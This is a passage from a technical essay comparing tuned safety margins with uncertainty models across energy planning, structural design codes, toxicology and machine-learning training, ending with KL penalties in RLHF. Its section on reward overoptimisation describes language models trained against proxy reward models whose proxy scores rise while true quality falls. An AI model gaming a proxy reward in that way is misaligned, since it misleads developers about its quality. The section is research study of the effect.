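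Powell and Ghadimi ran the search from several starting points, and most of the resulting plans did 20 to 50% better than the untuned deterministic plan, which has every coefficient set to 1. This is good evidence that tuning is worth the effort, but it doesn't show whether a tuned plan beats a stochastic programme, because the experiment didn't include one. Powell and Ghadimi argue that two-stage programmes do not model how forecasts evolve, which is a reason to expect such programmes to do badly here.

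The test conditions also favoured tuning. In the 2019 version, Ghadimi and colleagues measured the average profit over 1,000 random samples from the problem they had tuned on. This guards against a lucky choice of coefficients, but it does not show how the coefficients would perform if the wind forecasts became less accurate.

### Scenario trees and grid reserves

The main argument against stochastic programming is how much it has to simplify the future. Real planners make a decision, learn more, and then decide again. If the wind can take ten levels each hour, a single day has 10²⁴ possible paths. Powell (2014), in *Clearing the Jungle of Stochastic Optimization*, writes that a full multistage model is intractable for most applications, even with sampling, and that researchers therefore approximate many stages with two.

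In the two-stage version, the operator makes one decision and then learns the whole scenario at once. When planning the battery for 10 a.m., the operator already knows how much wind there will be at 3 p.m., so the battery is always full before a lull. Real operators don't know this in advance, and Ghadimi and colleagues conclude that two-stage models underestimate the effect of uncertainty.

Power grids show why a small sample of scenarios can also be a problem. Grid operators decide a day ahead which slow steam plants to start, and can call on gas turbines at an hour's notice or less. Engineers call this choice of plants unit commitment. *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (2026) models unit commitment as a two-stage programme that makes the on/off decisions first and sets output levels once demand is known, with a penalty for unmet demand.

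Ghadimi and colleagues object that a stochastic programme schedules spare capacity only where one of its scenarios needs it. Suppose that each hour has a 2% chance of a sudden drop in wind, independently of the other hours, and the planner samples 20 scenarios. The chance that no scenario contains a drop in a given hour is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about 16 of the day's 24 hours would get no spare capacity. An hour with a drop in one scenario would get too much, because the programme would give the drop a probability of 5% instead of 2%.

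Operators avoid this problem by requiring reserves at all hours. Perkins and Powell (2017), in *Robust unit commitment using the parametric cost function approximation*, write the rule as

maximum output − planned output ≥ θ × load.

The researchers say that no grid operator plans from an unmodified forecast, because it would never work. In their simulation of a power system with a lot of wind, the plan cut back steam generation in hours when wind was forecast. The wind then dropped, and some customers lost power. When the researchers included the drop in the planning model's input, it scheduled more steam, but only for those hours. A tuned requirement of 9 gigawatts kept spare gas turbine capacity available all week. Keeping that capacity available costs money even when the wind is steady, and the presentation doesn't compare this cost with that of a stochastic schedule.

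Careful sampling can reduce the problem of missing scenarios. King and Wallace devote a chapter to building scenario sets and testing whether the answer changes with a different set. But even a few well-chosen scenarios do not always beat a single average. *Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming* (2025) compared at least a dozen ways to choose ten scenarios, and also tested a plan based on the average outcome given current information. That plan had the lowest cost on new data in 10% of the test problems, a respectable share among so many methods.

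The storage experiment also shows the design and tuning difficulties that Powell and Ghadimi admit. They scaled the forecasts but could instead have set minimum and maximum battery levels, and they leave open which would work better. The search is noisy, and the cost does not fall smoothly towards a single best θ, so an algorithm may settle on a poor value. Many organisations also have no simulator, or have one that they don't trust. They would have to tune in the field, where each bad setting would cause real losses.

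### Options that a deterministic plan leaves out

King and Wallace have a more basic objection to adjusted deterministic plans. They argue that the best plans under uncertainty include decisions that only make sense when the future is unknown, so these plans are not deterministic plans with adjustments added ("something on top of something else").

Their example is a newsagent whose delivery truck holds 1,000 papers. A political paper earns $1.30, a business paper $1.20 and a regional paper $1.00. Each of the 1,000 customers wants either the political or the business paper, and buys the regional one if their first choice has sold out. A newsagent who knew the demand in advance would never order a regional paper.

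Suppose that 400 or 600 customers, with equal probability, want the political paper and the others want the business paper. Unsold papers take up space but lose no money. A plan based on average demand has 500 of each and earns $1,125 on average. The stochastic programme's plan has 400 political, 400 business and 200 regional papers, all 1,000 of which always sell, earning $1,200.

Multiplying the two forecasts by tuned numbers gets almost none of this gain. The best multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, which give 600 political and 400 business papers and earn $1,130. The forecast for the regional paper is zero because it is nobody's first choice, so no multiplier can add it to the order. The newsagent could instead tune the number of spaces reserved for regional papers, and would find that 200 is best, but someone first has to think of that parameter.

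A small change to the deterministic model reverses this result. King and Wallace's version assumes that the regional paper can sell in any quantity. Multiplying both forecasts by 0.8 then leaves 200 empty spaces, which the plan fills with regional papers, so tuning one number reproduces the stochastic plan.

In *Stochastic programming and the option of doing it differently* (Wallace, 2010), Wallace observes that option theory can value only those options, or rights to act later, that someone has already identified, while stochastic programming can help to find new ones. Tuning has the same limit as option theory. But even the stochastic programme orders regional papers only because the modeller has specified what disappointed customers do.

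*Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2010) proposes a test of whether a deterministic plan makes the wrong choices or just picks the wrong quantities. The test keeps the plan's skeleton, leaving at zero whatever the plan sets to zero, and optimises everything else over all the scenarios. The loss compared with the full stochastic plan is $70 for the newsagent. For the furniture company it is zero, because the deterministic plan makes the right products in the wrong numbers. *The Generalized Skeleton Solution* (2015) notes that a deterministic plan can be very useful in such cases even though its result is bad. A planner could run this test on a smaller version of a large problem to find out whether tuning the existing quantities is likely to be enough.

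The furniture company also has a hidden option, which is to make chairs. They cost $10.60 each and sell for $10, so no deterministic plan includes them. Suppose the company must buy wood and labour before it learns the demand but can decide what to make afterwards. Higle and Wallace show that, under the stochastic programme, the company buys enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand is low, it makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs, which recovers much of the money it spent on materials. The expected profit is $1,730, compared with $1,545 if it buys for average demand.

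Tuning can match this as well. A single multiplier of about 0.635 on the demand forecasts yields $1,718, and separate multipliers of 0.53 for desks and 0.88 for tables yield the full $1,730. But this only works if the simulator lets the company make chairs. A developer could easily leave them out, since the deterministic plan never makes any. In a simulator without chairs, the best purchase covers just 5 desks and 110 tables. It earns $1,160 in expectation, and it would earn no more in reality, because at low demand the desks and tables already use up all the finishing labour. The developer could not tell from the tuning results that a better purchase would earn $570 more.

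How well each method works also depends on the kind of decision. King and Wallace think stochastic programming is best suited to investments that the owner will later use under uncertainty, such as a factory or an airline timetable. They consider it less suitable for operations in which similar decisions recur at every step, and they concede that many large models can't be solved in practice. The hourly battery decisions in the storage experiment are of the recurring kind, where Powell and Ghadimi's method has the advantage.

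### Comparisons between the two

In his own summary of the method, Powell complains that researchers test stochastic programmes against untuned deterministic plans. Two studies from 2025 fit this description. One, *Power System Transition Planning*, compared a stochastic investment plan for a power system with a plan based on average values, using 10,000 new cases generated from historical load data. The deterministic plan did much worse, mainly because of its operating costs and the penalties for unserved demand and wasted power. Real planners would normally add a reserve margin, which would probably have prevented some of the shortages, so the study overstates what they would gain by switching to stochastic planning.

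*Joint Optimization of Service Routing and Scheduling in Home Health Care* (2025) found that stochastic plans for nurses' routes and visiting times were consistently cheaper than deterministic plans based on averages, which had no tuned slack between visits. The study averaged the cost over a set of samples. If these are the samples used for planning, the exact stochastic solution is by definition the cheapest plan for them. Computing time rose so steeply with problem size and the number of samples that the researchers settled on a test case of size 10 with 30 samples, which supports Powell and Ghadimi's point about computation.

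A fair comparison would give the deterministic and stochastic plans the same information, tune the deterministic one, and score both in a simulator more detailed than either planning model. *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring is feasible. It used 800 synthetic floods to test a stochastic plan for protecting Texas substations, at budgets of up to $80 million. It could have tested a tuned rule on the same floods, such as protecting every substation against its average flood plus a margin.

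The comparison should also include conditions that neither plan assumed. *InFlow* (2026) did this for seasonal energy storage, using a stochastic method that has its own tuned setting, a robustness parameter γ. Over 3,000 simulated years, raising γ from 0 to 5 increased the average cost slightly, by 0.003 in the model's units, and lowered the average cost of the worst 10% of years by 0.036. In a second simulation, where the dry season was worse than the planning model assumed, raising γ no longer increased the average cost and still gave protection in bad years.

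## What do engineering safety factors protect against?

Structural engineers have used tuned safety factors to protect buildings and bridges since the 19th century. Over the past 50 years they have also recalculated many of these factors from uncertainty models, so we can use their design codes to compare the two methods over a long period.

To apply a safety factor, engineers multiply the expected load by it and make the structure strong enough to carry the result. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Standard accounts list five things that a safety factor should cover: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how a structure fails, unforeseen kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, so the parts of the factor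 that cover them are the easiest to replace with a calculation.

### The same factor at two levels of risk

A beam fails when its load exceeds its strength. The reliability index, usually written β, is the gap between mean strength and mean load, divided by the combined standard deviation of the two:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength deviation² + load deviation²).

If load and strength are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below the mean, where β is the reliability index.

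Suppose a beam has a mean load of 100 units and a mean strength of 200, so its safety factor is 2. If the standard deviation is 20 for the strength and 15 for the load, the combined deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25 and the reliability index is 100/25 = 4.0. The beam then fails in about 3 cases in 100,000. If the load has a standard deviation of 40 instead, the combined deviation is 44.7, the index is 2.24, and the beam fails in about 1.3% of cases. The risk is about 400 times as high, although the safety factor is still 2.

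Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, derives the factor that a given index requires. If the strength's deviation stays at 10% of its mean, the beam with the more variable load needs a factor of 3 to bring its index back to 4.0. Elishakoff also shows that larger factors eventually stop helping, because the index approaches 1 divided by the strength's relative deviation. At a relative deviation of 30% the index can't exceed 3.3, so at least 4 beams in 10,000 fail however much material the engineer adds. The exact limit is an artefact of the normal distribution, which assigns those beams a strength below zero. But real structures can have a similar problem, because making every beam thicker won't prevent failures caused by a missing weld.

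Design codes partly correct for variation by applying the factor to cautious values instead of averages, usually a strength that 95% of samples exceed and a load that 95% of cases stay below (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007, *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*). In the example, the ratio between these two values is 1.34 with the steadier load and 1.01 with the more variable one, which reveals the difference in risk. If the code required a ratio of 1.34, the engineer would have to raise the mean strength from 200 to about 266 under the more variable load, reducing the failure probability from 1.3% to about 0.03%.

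### Several factors in place of one

A bridge carries its own weight (dead load) and traffic (live load). Engineers can predict dead load much better than live load, so a single safety factor for both gives uneven protection. Suppose the standard deviation is 10% of the mean for dead load and for strength, and 40% for live load. The table compares three invented bridges, each with a total mean load of 100.

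| Dead load | Live load | Strength with one factor of 2 | Index | Strength with factors of 1.5 (dead) and 2.6 (live) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 200 | 4.4 | 172 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 3.5 | 205 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 200 | 2.6 | 238 | 3.5 |

With the single factor, the bridge that carries mostly traffic is about 600 times as likely to fail as the one that carries mostly its own weight. Separate factors make the risks nearly equal, just as scaling the margin with the weather did for the car in fog.

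To choose such factors, code writers need a target for the index. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report from the US National Bureau of Standards, took its targets from existing buildings. The researchers calculated the index for common beams, columns and walls that followed the codes of the time, in steel, concrete, masonry and timber. In average practice, the index was about 3.0 under dead load combined with occupants or snow, 2.5 with wind, and 1.75 with earthquakes. The researchers then derived load factors to match these levels, such as 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for the weight of occupants and furniture. Engineers had therefore already settled how safe a building should be, by judgement and experience, and the uncertainty model spread the same safety more evenly.

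American bridge engineers took the same approach. The final edition of their old code multiplied dead load by 1.3 and live load by 2.17. The new code uses 1.25 for the structure, 1.50 for the road surface and 1.75 for traffic, and applies a resistance factor that reduces the calculated strength of some materials. The new code's target index is 3.5, which AASHTO (2010), the association of state highway officials that publishes the code, equates with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year life, or 2.7 in a million per year.

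That probability is for a single girder. Aspire (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, explains that neighbouring girders take on load from one that begins to fail, so a whole bridge is safer than the index suggests. Engineers can't easily check either probability against experience. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so nobody knows how much reserve strength they have.

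### Recalculating the factors with better data

The traffic data behind the bridge code came from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks, because no other reliable data existed. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, repeated the calibration with data on 34 million vehicles, which roadside systems had weighed in motion at 37 locations in 18 states. They calculated how much each vehicle would bend spans of 30 to 200 feet, and extrapolated to estimate the greatest effect in 75 years. Bridges designed to the existing code still had a reliability index of about 3.5, with little variation between materials, spans and amounts of traffic. One reason may be that the original surveyors mostly picked trucks that looked heavily loaded.

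The recalculated factors were 10 to 15% lower than those in the code, but not because traffic was lighter than the original data suggested. The original calibration had placed each factored load two standard deviations above the mean. Nowak and Iatsko used the design point, which is the most likely combination of load and strength at the moment of failure. For the beam with the steadier load, the design point is

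load: 100 + 4.0 × 15²/25 = 136, and strength: 200 − 4.0 × 20²/25 = 136.

This corresponds to a factor of 1.36 on the mean load and 0.68 on the mean strength. For the bridges in the study, the design point lay less than two standard deviations above the mean load, so the load factors fell.

The proposed load factors are lower, but they require slightly stronger bridges because the resistance factors are lower too. Take a steel girder with 50 units each of dead and live load. The existing code requires a strength of (1.25 × 50 + 1.75 × 50)/1.0 = 150 units. The proposed factors require (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50)/0.9 = 156 units, about 4% more. Nowak and Iatsko report increases of 3 to 5% for bending and about 5% for shear.

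They also kept some room for judgement. The calculated live load factor was between 1.40 and 1.50 on most spans, but they recommended 1.60. Newer tests suggested that girders can carry 5 to 10% more than the original calibration assumed, but they kept the old strength statistics because updating them needed further analysis. The new traffic data showed that real traffic exceeded the code's design load by more on short spans than on longer ones, so they concluded that the design load for short spans was too low.

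Engineers revisit these numbers regularly. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier update. Aspire's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* describes a later project on segmental bridges, since the original calibration covered only girder bridges. Such updates are practical because the calibration is on record. Engineers can replace an old truck survey with a better one and check whether the index is still near its target. If a factor rested on judgement alone, they would have no calculation to repeat.

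### Dangers without a meaningful probability

Even for loads and materials, the calculation depends on rare extremes that few tests reach. Suppose a type of beam has a mean strength of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. About 16% of beams are weaker than 180 whether strength follows a normal, a gamma or a lognormal distribution, so ordinary test results would look much the same under all three. But the share weaker than 120 is about 32 in a million under the normal, 1.5 in a million under the gamma and 0.2 in a million under the lognormal. Hansson calls this problem distribution arbitrariness and considers it a major reason engineers still use safety factors for dangers they would prefer to treat with probabilities.

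The other dangers on Hansson's list are harder to include in the calculation. Drivers with better brakes have gone faster or braked later, and nobody could have assigned this a meaningful probability before people drove the new cars. An engineer also can't easily adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved, so the ship should have none. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

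Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But in most applications, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

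This argument is strongest for errors in the expected load or strength. A safety factor of 2 protects a bridge if its engineer underestimates the traffic by 30%, whatever the reason for the mistake, but it may do nothing if a flood washes away the ground under a pier. Hansson notes that a safety factor usually guards against one particular mechanism, so a part may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue. A factor can therefore cover an unforeseen danger only if extra strength happens to help. The lifeboats protect people differently, because they still work if the whole theory of the hull is wrong.

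### Rules for finding what is safe enough

Clausen and Cantwell treat safety factor rules as methods for making decisions, not as definitions of the right decision. Classical decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result, which requires a probability and a value for every outcome. People can apply a safety factor rule without that information. Clausen and Cantwell give the example of the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would probably leave too little time for slow reactions, and four would add safety that most drivers don't need.

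People who follow such rules look for an option that is safe enough. Once a drug company has found a safe enough drug, for instance, it can stop looking for safer ones and work on making the drug cheaper. This saves effort, but the company never learns how much more safety it could have had at little cost.

In toxicology, a common rule starts with the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), a dose at which an animal study found no harm. The rule divides this dose by up to five factors:

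reference dose = NOAEL / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M).

U_A allows for differences between animals and humans, and U_H for unusually sensitive people. Both are commonly 10. U_S allows for studies much shorter than human exposure, U_D for gaps in the data, and M for anything else experts consider important. If the NOAEL is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and only the two factors of 10 apply, the reference dose is 0.04 milligrams per kilogram.

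These round numbers are not always cautious enough. Clausen and Cantwell give a hypothetical study in which the highest harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, and humans may be anywhere from 0.22 to 13 times as sensitive as rats. At the cautious end of both ranges, the highest harmless dose for humans is 2/13, or about 0.15 milligrams. The rule's factor of 10 for the difference between species allows 0.4 milligrams, more than twice that dose.

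Multiplying the factors can also have the opposite effect. Suppose that each of two factors of 10 is too small for 5% of chemicals, and that the two uncertainties are independent, lognormal and centred on a ratio of 1. The combined factor of 100 is then too small for only 1% of chemicals, though a toxicologist who multiplies the two factors may not realise this. A factor of about 26 would be enough for 95% of chemicals.

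Clausen and Cantwell think some long-standing safety factors may still deserve trust because people have adjusted them step by step after accidents and new research. Their values may have good reasons behind them even where nobody recorded the details. Clausen and Cantwell leave open how good new statistics must be to justify overriding such a factor. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found similar problems in engineering and toxicology but no sign that the two fields had communicated.

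### The reply from probabilistic designers

Alfred Freudenthal, an early advocate of probabilistic design, argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) that a single safety factor has no engineering significance beyond describing the middle of a distribution. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too. The factor of 2 in the two-beam example describes only the averages. Freudenthal wanted the probability of failure to replace the safety factor, or at least to be its only quantitative measure. He also wanted engineers to state how long a structure should last, because the probability of failure grows with time and designing for an infinite life is as unrealistic as designing for zero risk.

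Elishakoff quotes Freudenthal's complaint that engineers refine their stress calculations and then compare the results with limits based on dubious empirical factors. Elishakoff proposes keeping safety factors but using reliability to set their values. Engineers could take one factor they already accept, calculate the reliability it implies, and set the factors for other kinds of failure to give the same reliability.

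*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the Bayesian ideal of rationality, which gives every statement about the world a definite probability. This ideal is the most direct answer to the claim that some dangers have no probability. Suppose an analysis gives a beam a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true probability is 10%. The overall probability of failure is then about 13 in 100,000, more than four times the calculated figure. Most of the risk comes from the possible mistake, so a Bayesian would also want a stronger beam.

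Hansson and the Bayesian therefore agree that the original calculation is not cautious enough, but they disagree about whether the 1 in 1,000 figure means anything. Writing the figure down lets other engineers challenge it and compare it with past errors. But engineers cannot get it from strength tests, and doubling it nearly doubles the result. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969), by Ang and Amin, proposed a compromise in which engineers set an allowable risk and add a separate uncertainty factor for incomplete knowledge.

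Vrouwenvelder writes in *Reliability based structural design* (2014) that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, yet engineers still use other methods, such as robustness design and quality assurance. Elishakoff has criticised both safety factors and probabilistic analysis. In his book *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004), he warns that safety factors can create a false sense of security, and in the chapter *Non-Probabilistic Factor of Safety* he accuses probabilistic analysts of overlooking difficulties in their own calculations. In a 1991 essay on the reliability index, he showed that a structure's calculated reliability can be highly sensitive, and recommended models based on sets of possibilities when information is limited.

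### Safety reserves for learned models

Varshney carries safety factors and margins over to machine learning under the name "safety reserves". Let θ stand for what the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease will be. R(h, θ) is the average loss of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model they could have chosen if they had known θ. The developers choose the h that makes one of these as small as possible:

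factor: max over θ of R(h, θ)/R*(θ), or margin: max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

The two versions can favour different models. Suppose the best possible diagnostic model makes errors on 2% of patients in an ordinary season and 8% in an epidemic. Model A makes errors on 2% and 12%, and model B on 4% and 9%. At worst, A's error rate is 1.5 times that of the best possible model and B's is 2.0 times, so the factor favours A. The largest difference from the best possible model is 4 percentage points for A and 2 for B, so the margin favours B.

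Both of Varshney's numbers differ from a structural safety factor, which compares what a beam can carry with what it has to carry. They compare a model with the best possible model, so a model with a perfect ratio of 1.0 could still misdiagnose 8% of patients in an epidemic. The developers also have to decide which values of θ to consider. That set is an uncertainty model, and the reserve doesn't cover conditions outside it.

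Structural engineers can rely on safety factors partly because they know the main ways structures fail. Their codes cover yielding, buckling and other failures separately, and extra strength reduces the risk of each. Developers have no comparable list for a large neural network. Varshney explains that complex models may exploit quirks in their training data, and that their behaviour is hard to predict when those quirks disappear. Unfamiliar cases that a model classifies with high confidence resemble the beams with missing welds, because a stricter threshold may not catch them.

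Engineers have also measured how much their materials vary. Nowak and Iatsko cite a standard deviation of 3% of the mean for reinforcing steel and 1.5% for prestressing strands, and report that better quality control has made materials more predictable over 30 years. A steel bar has much the same strength whichever lorry crosses the bridge, but a learned model's error rate depends on its inputs, so developers can't measure its reliability separately from the conditions it is used in. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots can meet so many situations that training examples cannot cover even a modest share of them.

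Load and strength can also get worse together. Fog, for example, makes a self-driving car's task harder and its cameras less reliable. Elishakoff gives a version of the index for correlated load and strength, which subtracts twice their covariance inside the square root. For the beam with an index of 4.0, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the index to 3.3 and raises the failure probability from 3 in 100,000 to 50 in 100,000, but leaves the safety factor at 2.

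Bridges and their traffic also change slowly. The index was still near 3.5 about four decades after the Canadian survey, although even slow change can reduce a margin, as it has in some nuclear plants. But software developers can replace a learned model in a day. In the earlier example, instructions that made GPT-4o abstain when unsure barely worked on another company's model.

Developers can test a learned model far more extensively than engineers can test a bridge. They can run the model on millions of recorded cases and observe many of its errors, whereas engineers can't load thousands of finished bridges until they collapse. Developers therefore have far more evidence about conditions they have recorded or can simulate, but little about other conditions.

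An AI developer who copied only a safety factor from engineering, for instance as a margin in a rule for releasing models, would also leave out the practices that accompany it. Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that the traditional factor of 1.5 for aircraft structures is equivalent, on its own, to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Aircraft designers add other conservative measures at every stage.

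Some learned or sensor-based systems are enough like bridges for a calibrated safety factor to work. The tunnel robot is one example, because its designers had recorded its errors in fog and could expect ordinary fog to behave the same way next year. A language model that answers questions from the public is much less like a bridge, because its users can ask about anything, its errors have many causes that nobody fully understands, and its developer may replace it before anyone has collected enough failures to calibrate a factor.

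## Do penalties tuned in training hold after deployment?

A penalty coefficient usually acts only during training, whereas a bridge's safety factor lasts as long as the bridge stands. Developers choose a coefficient that makes the trained system keep unwanted outcomes, such as collisions or unsafe answers, at an acceptable level. Whether the system stays at that level after release depends on what the coefficient determined during training.

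### A penalty as a substitute for a limit

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of r·v for travelling at speed v and causes an expected harm of a·v²/2. Its developers want to keep the harm at or below 0.5. They don't impose this limit directly. Instead, the robot picks the speed that maximises

r·v − λ·a·v²/2,

where λ is the penalty coefficient. The best speed is r/(λ·a), at which going slightly faster would add as much penalty as reward. If r and a are both 1, setting λ to 1 gives a speed of 1 and a harm of exactly 0.5.

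Now suppose customers start paying twice as much for fast delivery, so r is 2. The robot doubles its speed and the harm rises to 2, four times the limit. The robot's model of harm is still correct, so a better model of collisions would not have helped. The coefficient sets how much reward the robot loses per unit of harm, so when speed earns more, the robot accepts more harm.

The table compares the penalty with a direct limit, under which the robot picks the highest speed whose predicted harm is at most 0.5.

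| Change | Harm with λ = 1 | Harm with a direct limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward rate r doubles | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harm rate a doubles, and the robot's model includes this | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Harm rate a doubles, but the robot's model still has the old value | 1 | 1 |

The direct limit still holds when the reward changes. It also avoids needless caution when the harm rate rises, since the penalised robot slows to half its old speed while the limited robot slows only to 71%. But both robots exceed the limit when the model of harm is wrong.

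Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should use limits for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences. One of their reasons is accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit relaxes it visibly.

They also show that sometimes no coefficient works. Suppose a system chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, with a cost of cos x, a harm of sin x and a harm limit of 0.5. The best permitted choice is 30 degrees. If the system minimises cos x + λ·sin x instead, it chooses 90 degrees for every λ below 1, with a harm of 1. For every λ above 1 it chooses 0 degrees, with no harm but the highest possible cost.

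### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual remedy is to adjust λ during training until the system meets the limit. After each step, the training program sets

new λ = old λ + η × (measured harm − limit),

and never lets λ fall below zero. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. If the robot starts with r = 2, λ = 1 and η = 0.5, its harm of 2 is 1.5 above the limit, so λ rises to 1.75. The harm then falls to 0.65 and λ rises to 1.83. It eventually settles at 2, where the speed is 1 and the harm is 0.5.

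Ramirez and colleagues tested this method on a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, both as fixed penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the method. None of the fixed coefficients brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The classifier was 84% accurate at the limit, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient. A finer search would probably have found a good coefficient, as the researchers acknowledge, but each attempt requires a training run. In another task, they needed seven runs to find a coefficient that removed about half of a network's connections. The adjusting method can do this in one run, and each run took 2% longer.

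Some problems, including the one with the angle, also need extra damping to stop λ from oscillating. If λ never stops growing, it often means the system can't meet the limit at all.

The adjustment requires a measurement of harm and a way to change the system's behaviour in response. Developers have both during training. After release, they usually keep the network's weights fixed, and they may not observe the harm, for example if users don't notice that an answer is wrong. A robot that recalculates its speed in use keeps the last λ from training and speeds up when the reward rises, as in the table. A robot with a trained network repeats the speeds it learned, so a change in the reward has no effect until someone retrains it, but those speeds do more harm if the streets become more crowded.

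Ramirez and colleagues accept that a system may meet a limit on its training data and break it after deployment, but they reply that fixed penalties have the same problem.

### The KL penalty in training on human feedback

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use the exact solution to this problem, which is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. They also explain that the penalty is equivalent to a limit on the KL, because every β corresponds to some limit. A developer who tries many values of β can therefore find the highest reward for any KL.

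However, the KL limit that corresponds to a given β depends on the rewards. If the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, the KL after training is s²/(2β²), which has the same form as the robot's harm. If developers keep the same β but switch to a reward model whose scores have twice the standard deviation, the KL quadruples. Many developers therefore adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions.

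Even a target that holds throughout training applies only to the average over the training prompts. Suppose 99% of these prompts have a KL of 5, and 1% are of an unusual type whose rewards are ten times as spread out. The KL for the unusual type is then 500, and the average is about 10. If the unusual type makes up 20% of prompts after release, the average rises to 104, although the model has not changed.

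Developers can at least choose β with fewer training runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to calculate the reward and the KL for any β from the reference model's own answers. About 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β need more. The calculation gives the best possible result, and in the researchers' experiments, standard training methods such as PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

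### Reward overoptimisation

A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the model can move from the reference model, in the hope that the reward model is accurate nearby, but it does not set a limit on harm. Beyond some distance, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true judge of quality. They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models and then trained language models on the proxy scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

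The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL, they found that the gain in gold score followed

d × (p − q × d) for best-of-n, and d × (p − q × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants p and q depend on the reward model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = p/(2q). Suppose a developer sets the KL limit at this point and later switches to a reward model with the same p but twice the q. The old limit now equals p/q for the new model, where the gain is zero, and the developer could not detect this loss from the proxy score.

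The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so a tuned KL limit might carry over between model sizes. It would not carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would have done. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

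### One coefficient for unequal errors

The KL coefficient (β) is the same for every answer, although the reward model's errors vary from answer to answer. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1 point. After training, the model gives the overrated answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. An error that raised both scores by 1 point would have no effect.

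Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β, so a larger β reduces the effect of the errors. But as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?*, a model should move away from the reference wherever developers can be confident of an improvement, and a uniform penalty doesn't distinguish those cases from the rest.

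An uncertainty model could. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which Hahami and three colleagues published in June 2026, derives the penalty for each answer in four steps:

1. Describe the plausible rewards for the answer with a probability distribution.
2. Imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β times the KL between the two.
3. Find the adversary's best choice, which multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales.
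4. Calculate the average reward under that choice and add the adversary's payment. The result is the effective reward, −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this reduces to the formula given earlier, μ − σ²/(2β).

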